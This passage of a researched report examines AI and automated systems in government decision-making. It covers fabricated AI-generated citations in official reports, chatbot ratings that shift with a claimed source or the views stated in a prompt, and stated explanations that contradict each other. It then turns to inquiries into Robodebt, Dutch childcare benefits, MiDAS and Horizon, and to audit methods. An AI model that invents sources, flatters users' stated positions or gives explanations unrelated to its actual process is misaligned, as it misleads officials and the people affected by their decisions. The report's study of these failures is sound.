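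Deloitte acknowledged that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code. The correspondence does not name the model used for the citations. Business Now's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian Government* says the corrected report discloses the use of GPT-4o, but Deloitte's letter links that model to the technical work.

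Deloitte agreed to repay A$97,587, the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000. It insisted that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations, which would mean that the false references had never supported them. Rudge called such citations "tokens of legitimacy".

According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment in March 2026, but the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, later withdrew it because its reference list included fictitious sources. Tech Newsday's *South Africa withdraws AI policy draft after fake academic sources discovered* (2026) gives his estimate that AI probably generated at least six of the 67 papers cited. In Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), AI-generated citations are only the "most plausible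 explanation". None of these reports names a model.

Software can find many invented references with little effort. According to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk, The Guardian's Australian edition compared the references in submissions to parliamentary inquiries with academic databases, then checked suspicious submissions by hand. It found apparently invented sources in at least 39 submissions. This method does not catch false claims about real studies. Checking references with another AI system can also fail, as when a Google AI service summarised one of the non-existent papers as if it were real.

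A closed list of approved sources, like the one the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor uses, should prevent most invented references, but the approved papers may themselves contain some. A Columbia University study of PubMed, a medical research database, found fabricated references in one in 277 papers from early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 from 2023, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

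A false statement without a reference is harder for software to detect and can do more harm. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* relays CNN's account of a military intelligence report that staff produced with a chatbot. The report wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as material for nuclear weapons, and American forces were preparing to board the ship when officials discovered the mistake. CNN relied on unnamed sources and could not establish which chatbot was involved, so the details are uncertain.

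### Answers that change with the wording

AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, tested chatbots with prompts like those an official might write. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) describes a test in which a policy analyst asks for help answering two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and one from the office of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right politician. Both emails ask which position the evidence most strongly supports. The draft reply to Esken's office favoured strong regulation, and the reply to Merz's office favoured caution, each with "medium confidence".

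Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But each email also stated the office's own view, so the answers may have followed that view rather than the politician's name or party. Either way, if a minister's staff describe her position in the prompt, the model may present that position as a finding. Marsh does not name the model and notes that similar changes often had no such effect.

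In another test, a chatbot rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power in Switzerland on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave 0.78 when the prompt attributed the argument to an economic institute, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same words to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The chatbot's explanation was that the foundation was unlikely to hold this view.

Michele Loi, who worked on the AlgorithmWatch project, describes the tests of sources in more detail in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026). The paper reports 26 runs from December 2025 and January 2026, 15 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 with GPT-4o. Most runs presented all the sources in one conversation, so earlier ratings may have influenced later ones. In eight runs, the ratings did not change.

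He then registered a larger study in advance and requested each rating separately. It produced 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialised evaluator. GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's newer models, gave these average ratings to two arguments about American AI policy:

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
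| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

If the model simply preferred one organisation, the gap between the columns would be the same in both rows. Loi measures how much the gap depends on the argument:

(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301.

The national security argument was judged much less favorably when it came from an anti-war group, but the source barely affected how the civil rights argument was judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also showed effects above 0.05, Loi's reference point for size, on some German and Swiss topics. The older GPT-4o stayed below 0.05 on every pair.

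Other research suggests that newer models are less sensitive to wording. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested models' moral judgments by adding an opinion to the prompt. GPT-4o adopted the opinion in 80.6 per cent of trials when the prompt presented it as the model's own view, and in 10.8 per cent when the wording was neutral. Such effects were much weaker in five newer models. The two studies set different tasks, so their results do not necessarily conflict, but an agency cannot assume that replacing its model will remove the sensitivity to wording.

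Loi wants models to give some weight to an argument's source. If a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, its willingness to oppose its usual allies is some evidence that it finds the case convincing. But a reader needs to know whether a model gave an argument a low rating because the evidence was weak or because the argument was unexpected from that author. Models may also have trouble judging the evidence itself. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and found that they did not accurately distinguish arguments that the original human studies had classed as strong from those classed as weak.

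Researchers have to guess what officials type into chatbots, because governments release few of the prompts. According to Marsh, New Scientist obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle had put to ChatGPT as Britain's technology secretary, but the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often uses chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts, but his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used any in his official role. An auditor who has a memo but not the prompt behind it cannot test whether different wording would have reversed the advice.

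### One-sided framing

A text can favour one side even if all its facts and references are correct. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists several techniques that can have this effect:

- relying mainly on sources from one side;
- calling one expert "respected" and another "partisan";
- attributing an opinion to unnamed "experts" or "critics";
- giving a fringe view the same weight as a consensus;
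- presenting a partisan view as common sense.

Suppose a model assesses the earlier proposal to end a benefit after six months. It cites three real studies that found more people in work, and adds that "critics say" the change could cause hardship, but it leaves out equally good studies of rent arrears. An official who checked every reference would find nothing wrong. She could discover the omission by asking for the same analysis for an opponent of the policy and comparing the studies cited in each version.

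Giving a weak argument equal space is also a form of bias, so adding balance does not always help. Someone who knows the subject has to judge how much weight each study deserves.

### Persuasive text and stated reasons

A well-written analysis can influence reviewers even when it is wrong, and a general warning may not help them judge whether it is right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), conversations with ChatGPT corrected some of the participants' mistaken beliefs, but short messages implying that it was biased against their political party reduced this correction by 28 per cent. The researchers had instructed the model to remain truthful, so the warning made people less receptive to information that was meant to be accurate. The study used an online sample and one family of models, but officials might react in the same way to a label that only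 identifies a memo as written by AI.

A reviewer might instead ask the model to explain its conclusion. Loi's transcripts show why this is weak evidence, since the model used a speaker's unexpected position to justify both a lower rating and a higher one. In separate runs, Claude Sonnet 4 rated arguments about Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. It lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the prompt attributed the argument to Esken, on the grounds that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's support for public spending. It raised its rating of an argument for reform from 0.65 to 0.75 when the prompt attributed it to Christian Lindner, on the grounds that a fiscal conservative's change of mind made the case more credible.

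In both runs a politician appeared to depart from an expected position, but the model treated this as a weakness in one and a strength in the other. Either explanation would seem reasonable to an auditor who read only that one. The model also ended one conversation with the principle that an argument's strength does not depend on who makes it, and another with the opposite principle, that the source is important.

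Loi cautions that a written explanation may not describe the process that produced a rating. An auditor can use the explanation to form a suspicion, such as that the author's party affected the rating, but then has to test it by changing the name and rerunning the prompt.

### Advice to a cabinet

None of these studies measured how an AI advisor to a cabinet affects its decisions. The closest evidence concerns caseworkers and adjudicators, who handle many similar questions under written rules. Ministers make fewer, more varied decisions, receive advice from their own officials, and bargain with one another.

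A government could randomly choose which agenda items come with the AI analysis, but detecting a moderate effect might take years of meetings. What ministers learned from one item could also affect the next, as in the Dane County bail trial. A simpler test would ask each minister to record a provisional view before reading the analysis and a final view afterwards. This would show how often ministers changed their minds after reading it, though the discussion between the two records could also have caused the change. Researchers could also plant errors in mock papers for a practice meeting, much as an office could in its caseworkers' queues.

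## Official inquiries into systems that failed

Four government computer systems led officials to wrongly accuse people of owing money, committing fraud or stealing: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch tax authority's checks on childcare benefits, Michigan's unemployment insurance system MiDAS and the British Post Office's Horizon. As far as the official accounts show, only the Dutch authority used machine learning, to choose which applications to check. The other three relied on fixed rules or ordinary software. The inquiries are still relevant to AI because they mostly describe how institutions treated the output, and an office can treat a modern AI model's score the same way.

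| System | Kind of software | Output | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Data matching and a fixed formula | A debt | The formula assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine-learning model | A selection of applications to check | The model used nationality, and officials demanded full repayment for small mistakes |
| MiDAS | Automated processing of imported data | A finding of fraud | The software often lacked the data it needed |
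| Horizon | Accounting software | The balance a branch should have | Defects created false shortfalls |

### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australian law bases a welfare payment on what the recipient earned in each fortnight, but Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, relied on annual income figures from the tax office. The Department of Human Services spread a person's income evenly over the year. It then based debts on the difference between this average and the income people had reported, as the social policy professor Peter Whiteford explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

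Suppose Maya, a student, has no job from July to December and correctly receives a benefit for those 13 fortnights. In January she starts work, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights of the tax year. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

Maya's income for the year is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone who really earned that amount would be entitled to

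600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200.

Maya received A$600 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, so the formula calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, even though she owes nothing. Whiteford points out on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

The formula can also miss real debts. If another claimant hid earnings of A$1,400 in each of three fortnights and earned nothing else all year, she would owe A$1,800. But her average income would be about A$162 a fortnight, which is too low to reduce her benefit.

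The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage does not show how large the differences were, but it should have ruled out using an average as proof of a debt.

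### The human steps in Robodebt

Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that her income had been steady. Under the new scheme, averaging was supposed to remain a last resort, because recipients could first enter their real income for each fortnight.

When the department tested the Robodebt process on 2,600 people in 2015, about 60 per cent did not respond, although officials had budgeted for a much higher response rate. The scheme also covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator. Even people who answered the letter might no longer have payslips showing when they had earned the money.

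After heavy public criticism in early 2017, the department added a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. This step could catch a mistyped number, but it did not change the formula. An employee who applied the formula correctly to Maya's income would still produce a debt of A$5,200.

The department defended its record by reporting that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20 per cent the error rate. The 80 per cent figure was misleading because the department treated its own calculation of a debt as proof that the debt existed, so Maya's case would have counted as a success.

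### Warnings that officials did not act on

In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. Another official there strongly advised against the proposal in January 2015. The next month the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a brief that said the plan needed new legislation. The version of the proposal that went to the Cabinet's spending committee in March did not explicitly mention averaging, and claimed that how officials assessed income would not change.

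The royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, concluded that this version was likely to mislead ministers who did not know the plan's history. It found that Morrison had allowed this to happen by not asking why the legal problem had disappeared. It attributed the officials' conduct largely to the government's demand for savings. One official testified about a fear of delivering bad news.

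Staff who handled cases also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned colleagues in early 2016 that the process did not identify all the information needed to investigate a discrepancy. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, and the commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

That month the department's acting head had asked for legal advice about averaging. The commission found that the permanent head told staff to stop working on the request because she was concerned that the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful. The Ombudsman was investigating Robodebt at the time and depended on the two departments for information. The commission concluded that both departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office.

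Tribunal members could ask for the evidence behind a debt, which made them harder to mislead. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that Terry Carney, the legal scholar whose article Deloitte later cited under a false title, made his first Robodebt ruling in March 2017. The tribunal cancelled debts that lacked supporting evidence. An appeal could have produced a ruling that was much harder to ignore, but the department did not appeal and kept using averaging for other people. One official warned in an email that failing to appeal would "open up Pandora's box", according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

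Robodebt lasted until November 2019, when the Australian government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* acknowledges that the checks within government should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It increased its checks in 2013, after a Bulgarian gang fraudulently claimed other benefits. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, describes a risk model that used several dozen indicators and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory, at least between March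 2016 and October 2018.

Employees checked the selected applications manually and could ask for more documents. But if they found even a small mistake, such as a missing signature, they could demand the whole year's allowance back.

Suppose childcare costs a family €10,000 a year. The state pays €9,000 and the parents should pay €1,000, but they pay only €600. If the authority adjusted the allowance to the €9,600 actually paid, it would owe the family 90 per cent of that, or €8,640, and the parents would have to return €360. Under the "all or nothing" approach, they had to return €9,000.

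Parents could ask for a repayment plan that took account of their income, but officials refused if they thought a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence. The parent in this example would then owe €375 a month for two years. Officials rejected about two-thirds of requests on this ground, often without a second assessor. A common reason was that parents had reported late that childcare had stopped.

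The tax authority also investigated childcare organisations and stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used them, before looking at each family. Senior officials assumed, without supporting data, that 80 per cent of these parents were in the wrong. Even on that assumption, about 46 of the 232 families in one case, known as CAF 11, would have been innocent.

The inquiry is weak evidence about the risk model because it concentrated on ministers and senior officials, and its remit did not include blacklists or the use of nationality in risk profiles. It cannot show how many of the families came under suspicion because of the model. A better model might have reduced discrimination, but it would not have changed the repayment rule or helped a family whose childcare provider was under investigation.

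### Dutch courts and ministers

In 2009 the government's lawyer advised the tax authority that it could reduce an allowance in proportion to the mistake, and called the stricter approach only "arguable". The authority chose the stricter approach anyway, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted it.

The ruling made the policy harder to change. In late 2012 the junior finance minister responsible, Frans Weekers, wanted one group of parents to pay only their missing contributions. That December the court upheld full repayment in another ruling. His officials then told him full repayment was the only legal option, and he gave way. When tax officials proposed a more lenient rule in 2014, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs opposed it, and neither minister pursued the matter.

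The national ombudsman published a critical report on CAF 11 in August 2017. An internal memo from that March had already admitted errors and recommended compensation, but nobody told Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, about it. In September Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic. The next minister treated the case as isolated until 2019.

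The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach in October 2019. The next month, an advisory committee found institutional bias in the CAF 11 case. In 2020, the parliamentary inquiry concluded that parliament, the tax authority and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law.

Parliament ordered a second inquiry to explain how this could have happened. The inquiry's report was the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law", 2024). According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), it found that spending cuts and digital services had left people with less help completing forms, while stricter laws led agencies to punish innocent mistakes more severely.

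### Counting the errors in Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefit and whether they had committed fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which carries a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes a major fault in importing data into the US$47 million system. MiDAS often accused people of fraud based on incomplete information, and it ran for nearly two years without active human oversight.

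Accused people could appeal, but Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that poor notices prevented some from doing so in time. Appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). One lawyer described people taking time off work for a fraud hearing and learning on arrival that their case had been dismissed. A dismissal did not require anyone to find out why the software was wrong.

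The backlog was a visible warning. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency’s alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that in autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start checking the system's findings. State auditors, journalists and a later review of old cases then showed how often the system had been wrong. Published error figures differ because they cover different cases.

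| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 53,633 | Fraud cases flagged between late 2013 and mid-2015 |
| 92% | Appeals in which the fraud finding did not stand |
| 93% | Wrong findings among a set of reviewed cases that the computer had decided |
| At least 20,000 | People falsely accused |
| 47.5% | Findings reversed by May 2017 in a further review |

The appeals figure covers only people who challenged the accusation, and they may have had stronger cases than those who did not. The 93 per cent figure comes from a state review made public in December 2016. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) explains that the review covered only some of the 53,633 cases, so it would be wrong to conclude that about 50,000 people were innocent. Associated Press (2017) adds that the rate applies to cases that the computer system decided.

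The further review covered about 28,000 cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had confirmed 52.5 per cent of those it had examined that year. The error rate may have been lower because staff were more involved in these cases, though the agency was also judging its own findings.

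If the first review found the 20,000 false accusations, it covered roughly 21,500 cases. Adding the other 28,000 gives close to the total flagged, so the two groups probably overlap little. Reversing 47.5 per cent of the second group would add about 13,300 errors, for a total of roughly 33,000. This is only an estimate, because the agency published the rate before finishing the review.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

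Horizon was accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to Post Office branches. It calculated how much money and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, who ran the branch, responsible for the shortfall. But a software defect could create an apparent shortfall when nothing was missing. For example, if the software recorded a £2,000 cash deposit twice, it would calculate that the branch should have £4,000 from a customer who had handed over only £2,000.

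People accused on the basis of Horizon's records had more formal protection than those affected by the other systems, because the Post Office had to prove theft or false accounting in a criminal court. Even so, courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

For most of this period, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The presumption saves time when nobody seriously disputes a record, such as the time of a phone call. But a subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall needed evidence of a defect, and the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled most of the records that could provide it. A judge could also mistake the lack of evidence for a sign that the software was reliable.

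The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior and some less senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make errors. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that they were very reluctant to accept this when giving evidence. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the system was accurate.

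Subpostmasters exposed the problem by suing as a group. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that defects in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. The official account of who was to blame is still incomplete. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) covers compensation and the effects on victims, though the inquiry has also investigated the prosecutions and what Post Office and Fujitsu executives knew.

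### Compensation and punishment

Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some people died by suicide after receiving debts. As part of a 2021 class action settlement, the government agreed not to recover invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

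The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024 and won a larger one. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives the additional compensation as A$475 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each.

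People had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive anything (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). Some of the 400,000 people may not have qualified or may have had little to claim. Others may have ignored the notice or never seen it, as happened with many of the original debt letters.

The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC found, in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the other department while preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors, because important admissions made during its investigation are inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

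The anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. A minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the royal commission's criticism. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the other investigations recommended in a sealed chapter of the royal commission's report are also complete.

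In the Netherlands, the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, accepting political responsibility for the treatment of childcare benefit claimants. DutchNews.nl (2021) reports that the authorities had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, and that the government promised each affected family at least €30,000. Hundreds of children had been taken from their homes. Redress was slower than the resignation. *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports that by February 2024 many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, and one couple were still trying to get their children back from foster care.

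Payments to Horizon's victims have been much larger on average. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its response to the inquiry's first volume, reports more than £1.2 billion paid to 9,100 people, or about £132,000 each. The Post Office's main scheme for shortfalls closed to new applications on 31 January 2026. Williams criticised the Post Office and the government for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to compensation. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) records his recommendation that they promise payments equal to what a civil court would award.

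The inquiry found a real possibility that 13 people took their own lives because of Horizon, and at least 59 had contemplated suicide. Police are waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending charges to prosecutors. In mid-2026, Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible publication date and called even that "deeply unlikely".

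### What the failures have in common

In all four cases, accused people had to disprove a claim that the institution had not properly established. Maya would have needed old payslips, and a subpostmaster needed evidence of a software defect. In CAF 11, one missing document could cost a family several years' allowance. In Michigan, people had to answer the agency's poorly explained accusations. In every case, the affected person also had to start any challenge, which is one of the four accountability gaps described earlier.

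Shifting the burden of proof also makes the system look more accurate. When someone can't find a payslip, misses a deadline or gives up, the agency's records show the finding against them as correct. An agency that judges its software by the number of successful appeals will therefore underestimate the software's errors.

Institutions also dealt with complaints one at a time. An Australian tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but the same formula continued to produce debts for others. Dutch ministers regarded CAF 11 as an exception. To address this problem, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments send important tribunal cases to senior officials and that the tribunal publish significant first-instance rulings. It also recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and considering a body to monitor and audit them. The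 Australian government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

These reforms would help most where courts find the error and officials ignore it. That happened with Robodebt, and to some extent in Michigan, where the agency kept using MiDAS while losing most fraud appeals. In the Netherlands and England, sending the rulings to senior officials would only have reassured them, because Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years and English courts convicted subpostmasters on Horizon's figures.

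Pressure to save money is less clearly a common cause. Robodebt was a budget measure, and the Dutch tax authority received €25 million for extra checks that it had to recoup every year by reducing incorrect payments. In both cases, finding fewer errors would have meant missing a financial target. In Michigan and at the Post Office, the evidence points more directly to faulty software and misplaced confidence in it.

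Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so these patterns do not show how often an AI system with a formal role will fail. Many offices may handle complaints one at a time or ask claimants for old documents without causing a scandal. Others may catch the errors, as staff in Allegheny County did with many scores that were too low. Estimating how often such mistakes do serious harm would require examining systems chosen regardless of whether they had already failed, which routine audits can sometimes do.

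## How an AI system's output is checked

Routine audits can measure how often a system is wrong before its errors cause a scandal. According to *Algorithmic audit*, a paper by the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, auditors may check an organisation's documents, test a system's outputs or inspect its inner workings. Documents and code can look sound even when the outputs are wrong. In Allegheny County, a fault made the scoring tool read facts about some families as zero. Auditors therefore need to test outputs, although each kind of test misses some errors.

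### Finding the errors a system misses

Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims, of which 5,000 are wrong. Its scoring system flags 10,000 claims.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,100 | 7,900 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,900 | 87,100 | 90,000 |

If the office investigates only flagged claims, it will find up to 2,100 errors and miss the other 2,900. An auditor can estimate the number missed by investigating 1,000 unflagged claims chosen at random. About 3.2 per cent of unflagged claims are wrong, so she should find about 32 errors. At that rate, she would estimate 2,880 errors among all 90,000 unflagged claims.

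Another random sample might have contained 25 errors or 40. For a share p in a sample of n claims, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which is 1.1 percentage points here. The missed total is therefore probably between 1,900 and 3,900. Even the lower figure is close to the number of errors the system found.

An auditor who wants to estimate all the errors must divide her time between flagged and unflagged claims. The standard method gives more checks to larger and more varied groups, so about 800 of every 1,000 investigations in this office would go to unflagged claims. When nobody knows the error rates, a small pilot can help decide how to divide the checks. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) checked labels that the language model Qwen had given to LinkedIn data. People read 350 records without seeing the labels, and comparing their answers with Qwen's showed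 62 misses and eight false positives, so the next round of checks concentrated on records Qwen had not labeled.

The estimate also depends on how thorough the investigations are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how American states check food stamp cases. Each month they draw a random sample of households receiving the benefit. State auditors re-examine each file, interview the household again and collect new information. They record which part of the case was wrong and why, distinguishing a caseworker's typing error from a job the claimant never disclosed. An auditor who only reread the file could find the typing error but would probably miss the job. The sample excludes households that the state wrongly turned away.

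An AI system that reads only the file also misses errors that the file doesn't show. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system that flags specific discrepancies for staff to check before the state pays. In the simulation, relying on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with these flags. But Chohlas-Wood assumed that the system flags 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file, and that 80 per cent of its flags are right. A state would have to test both assumptions on its own cases before counting on the saving.

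### Comparing a system with a control group

Employees at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions review a random sample of the loan requests that its Universal Credit Advances model rated low risk, according to the department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). The department combines these with a random sample of high-risk requests to form a control group. Employees found fraud 2.9 times as often among the requests the model rated high risk as in the control group.

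The assessment describes the two parts of the control group as combined "in equal proportions". This cannot mean half of each, because the control group would then have at least half the fraud rate of the high-risk requests, and the ratio could not exceed 2. It presumably means that the department sampled the same fraction of both, so that the control group resembles requests as a whole. In that case,

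share of all fraud found = ratio × share of requests flagged.

In the invented office, 21 per cent of flagged claims are wrong, compared with 5 per cent of all claims, a ratio of 4.2. Because the system flags a tenth of claims, it finds 42 per cent of the errors. With a ratio of 2.9, a model would find 29 per cent of fraud if it flagged a tenth of requests, but only 2.9 per cent if it flagged one in a hundred.

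Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the Advances model because the scale of its use is withheld from its transparency register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. In a December 2025 letter, DWP said that it had no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact share of requests that are fraudulent, and that it inferred the level from wider statistics. The random checks on low-risk requests might give a better figure if DWP did enough of them and investigated each request thoroughly.

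The ratio can also make the model look better than it is, because the department counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses the request, even if the request was honest.

### Testing the reviewers

To find out how often reviewers uphold false flags, the invented office can mix made-up claims into their queues. Suppose it plants 200 correct claims with false flags, each with evidence in the file that the flag is wrong, and staff uphold 80 of them, or 40 per cent. If they treat real claims the same way, about 3,160 of the 7,900 false flags will stand. Even if staff also uphold every true flag, the share of upheld flags that are wrong is

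3,160 / (3,160 + 2,100) = 60%.

The office would record 5,260 confirmed errors among 10,000 flags, an apparent success rate of 53 per cent, when the true rate was 21 per cent.

The office should also plant some true errors, since otherwise a reviewer who clears everything would get a perfect score. The test also needs enough planted claims. With 200, the true figure behind the 40 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 47 per cent. *CleanScore* (2026), a study of audits of AI benchmarks, planted effects of known size in its data to see whether an audit would detect them. With 100 questions, one version of the audit never detected effects of up to ten percentage points and detected a 20-point effect only 4 per cent of the time, so a clean result from it would be almost worthless.

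Planted claims show how many false flags survive review, but not whether the flags caused the mistakes. To test this, reviewers can record a provisional decision before they see the flag and a final one afterwards. Suppose they provisionally decide to stop payment on 50 of the 200 planted claims, then stop 80 after seeing the flags. The flags account for a net 30 mistakes, while the other 50 suggest that staff need better training or clearer files. The flags may have a larger effect in normal work, where staff see them first and have no earlier decision to defend.

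The DWP hides the risk score altogether from employees who review requests for advances, and does not tell them that the model made the referral. Some of their cases are low risk, so they can't assume that every request is suspicious. They therefore can't defer to a particular score, though they may still suspect a request because it has reached them. Hiding the score also has a drawback if it would have helped them, as scores seem to have helped the child welfare teams in Larimer County.

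Override logs take less extra work than planted claims because staff produce them as they work. A useful log includes the score, the decision, the reason and the time spent on the file. It can show that one caseworker upholds 98 per cent of flags while colleagues with similar claims uphold half, or that nobody has opened the payslips for a month. The auditor then has to reinvestigate a random sample of both upheld and overridden flags to learn which decisions were right, and even then will not see a change in how staff weigh risk, like the one Green and Chen found.

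### Calibration

To test calibration, an auditor groups claims with similar scores and compares the system's stated likelihood of an error with the share of claims that investigators find to be wrong. Suppose the hypothetical system flags any claim it rates at 10 per cent or more, and large random samples from each group give these results.

| Average stated likelihood | Claims | Errors implied by the scores | Actual errors | Actual rate |
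|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90,000 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 3.2% |
| 15% | 6,000 | 900 | 900 | 15% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 900 | 750 | 25% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 45% |

One summary of such a table is the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between the stated and actual rates, weighted by the number of claims in each group:

(1,100 + 0 + 150 + 150) / 100,000 = 1.4 percentage points.

The result looks good mainly because 90 per cent of the claims are in the lowest group, where the gap is only 1.2 points. But that gap adds up to 1,100 more missed errors than the scores imply, and the highest scores are 15 points too high. The auditor should report each group separately, because a caseworker who sees a score of "60 per cent" needs to know that scores in that group are 15 points too high.

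### Error rates by group

A system can be accurate overall and still make more mistakes about some groups than others. The DWP's fairness assessment compares groups on how often the model refers their requests and how often employees then refuse those referred requests. In the next table, a value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Rate of referral | Share of referrals refused |
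|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
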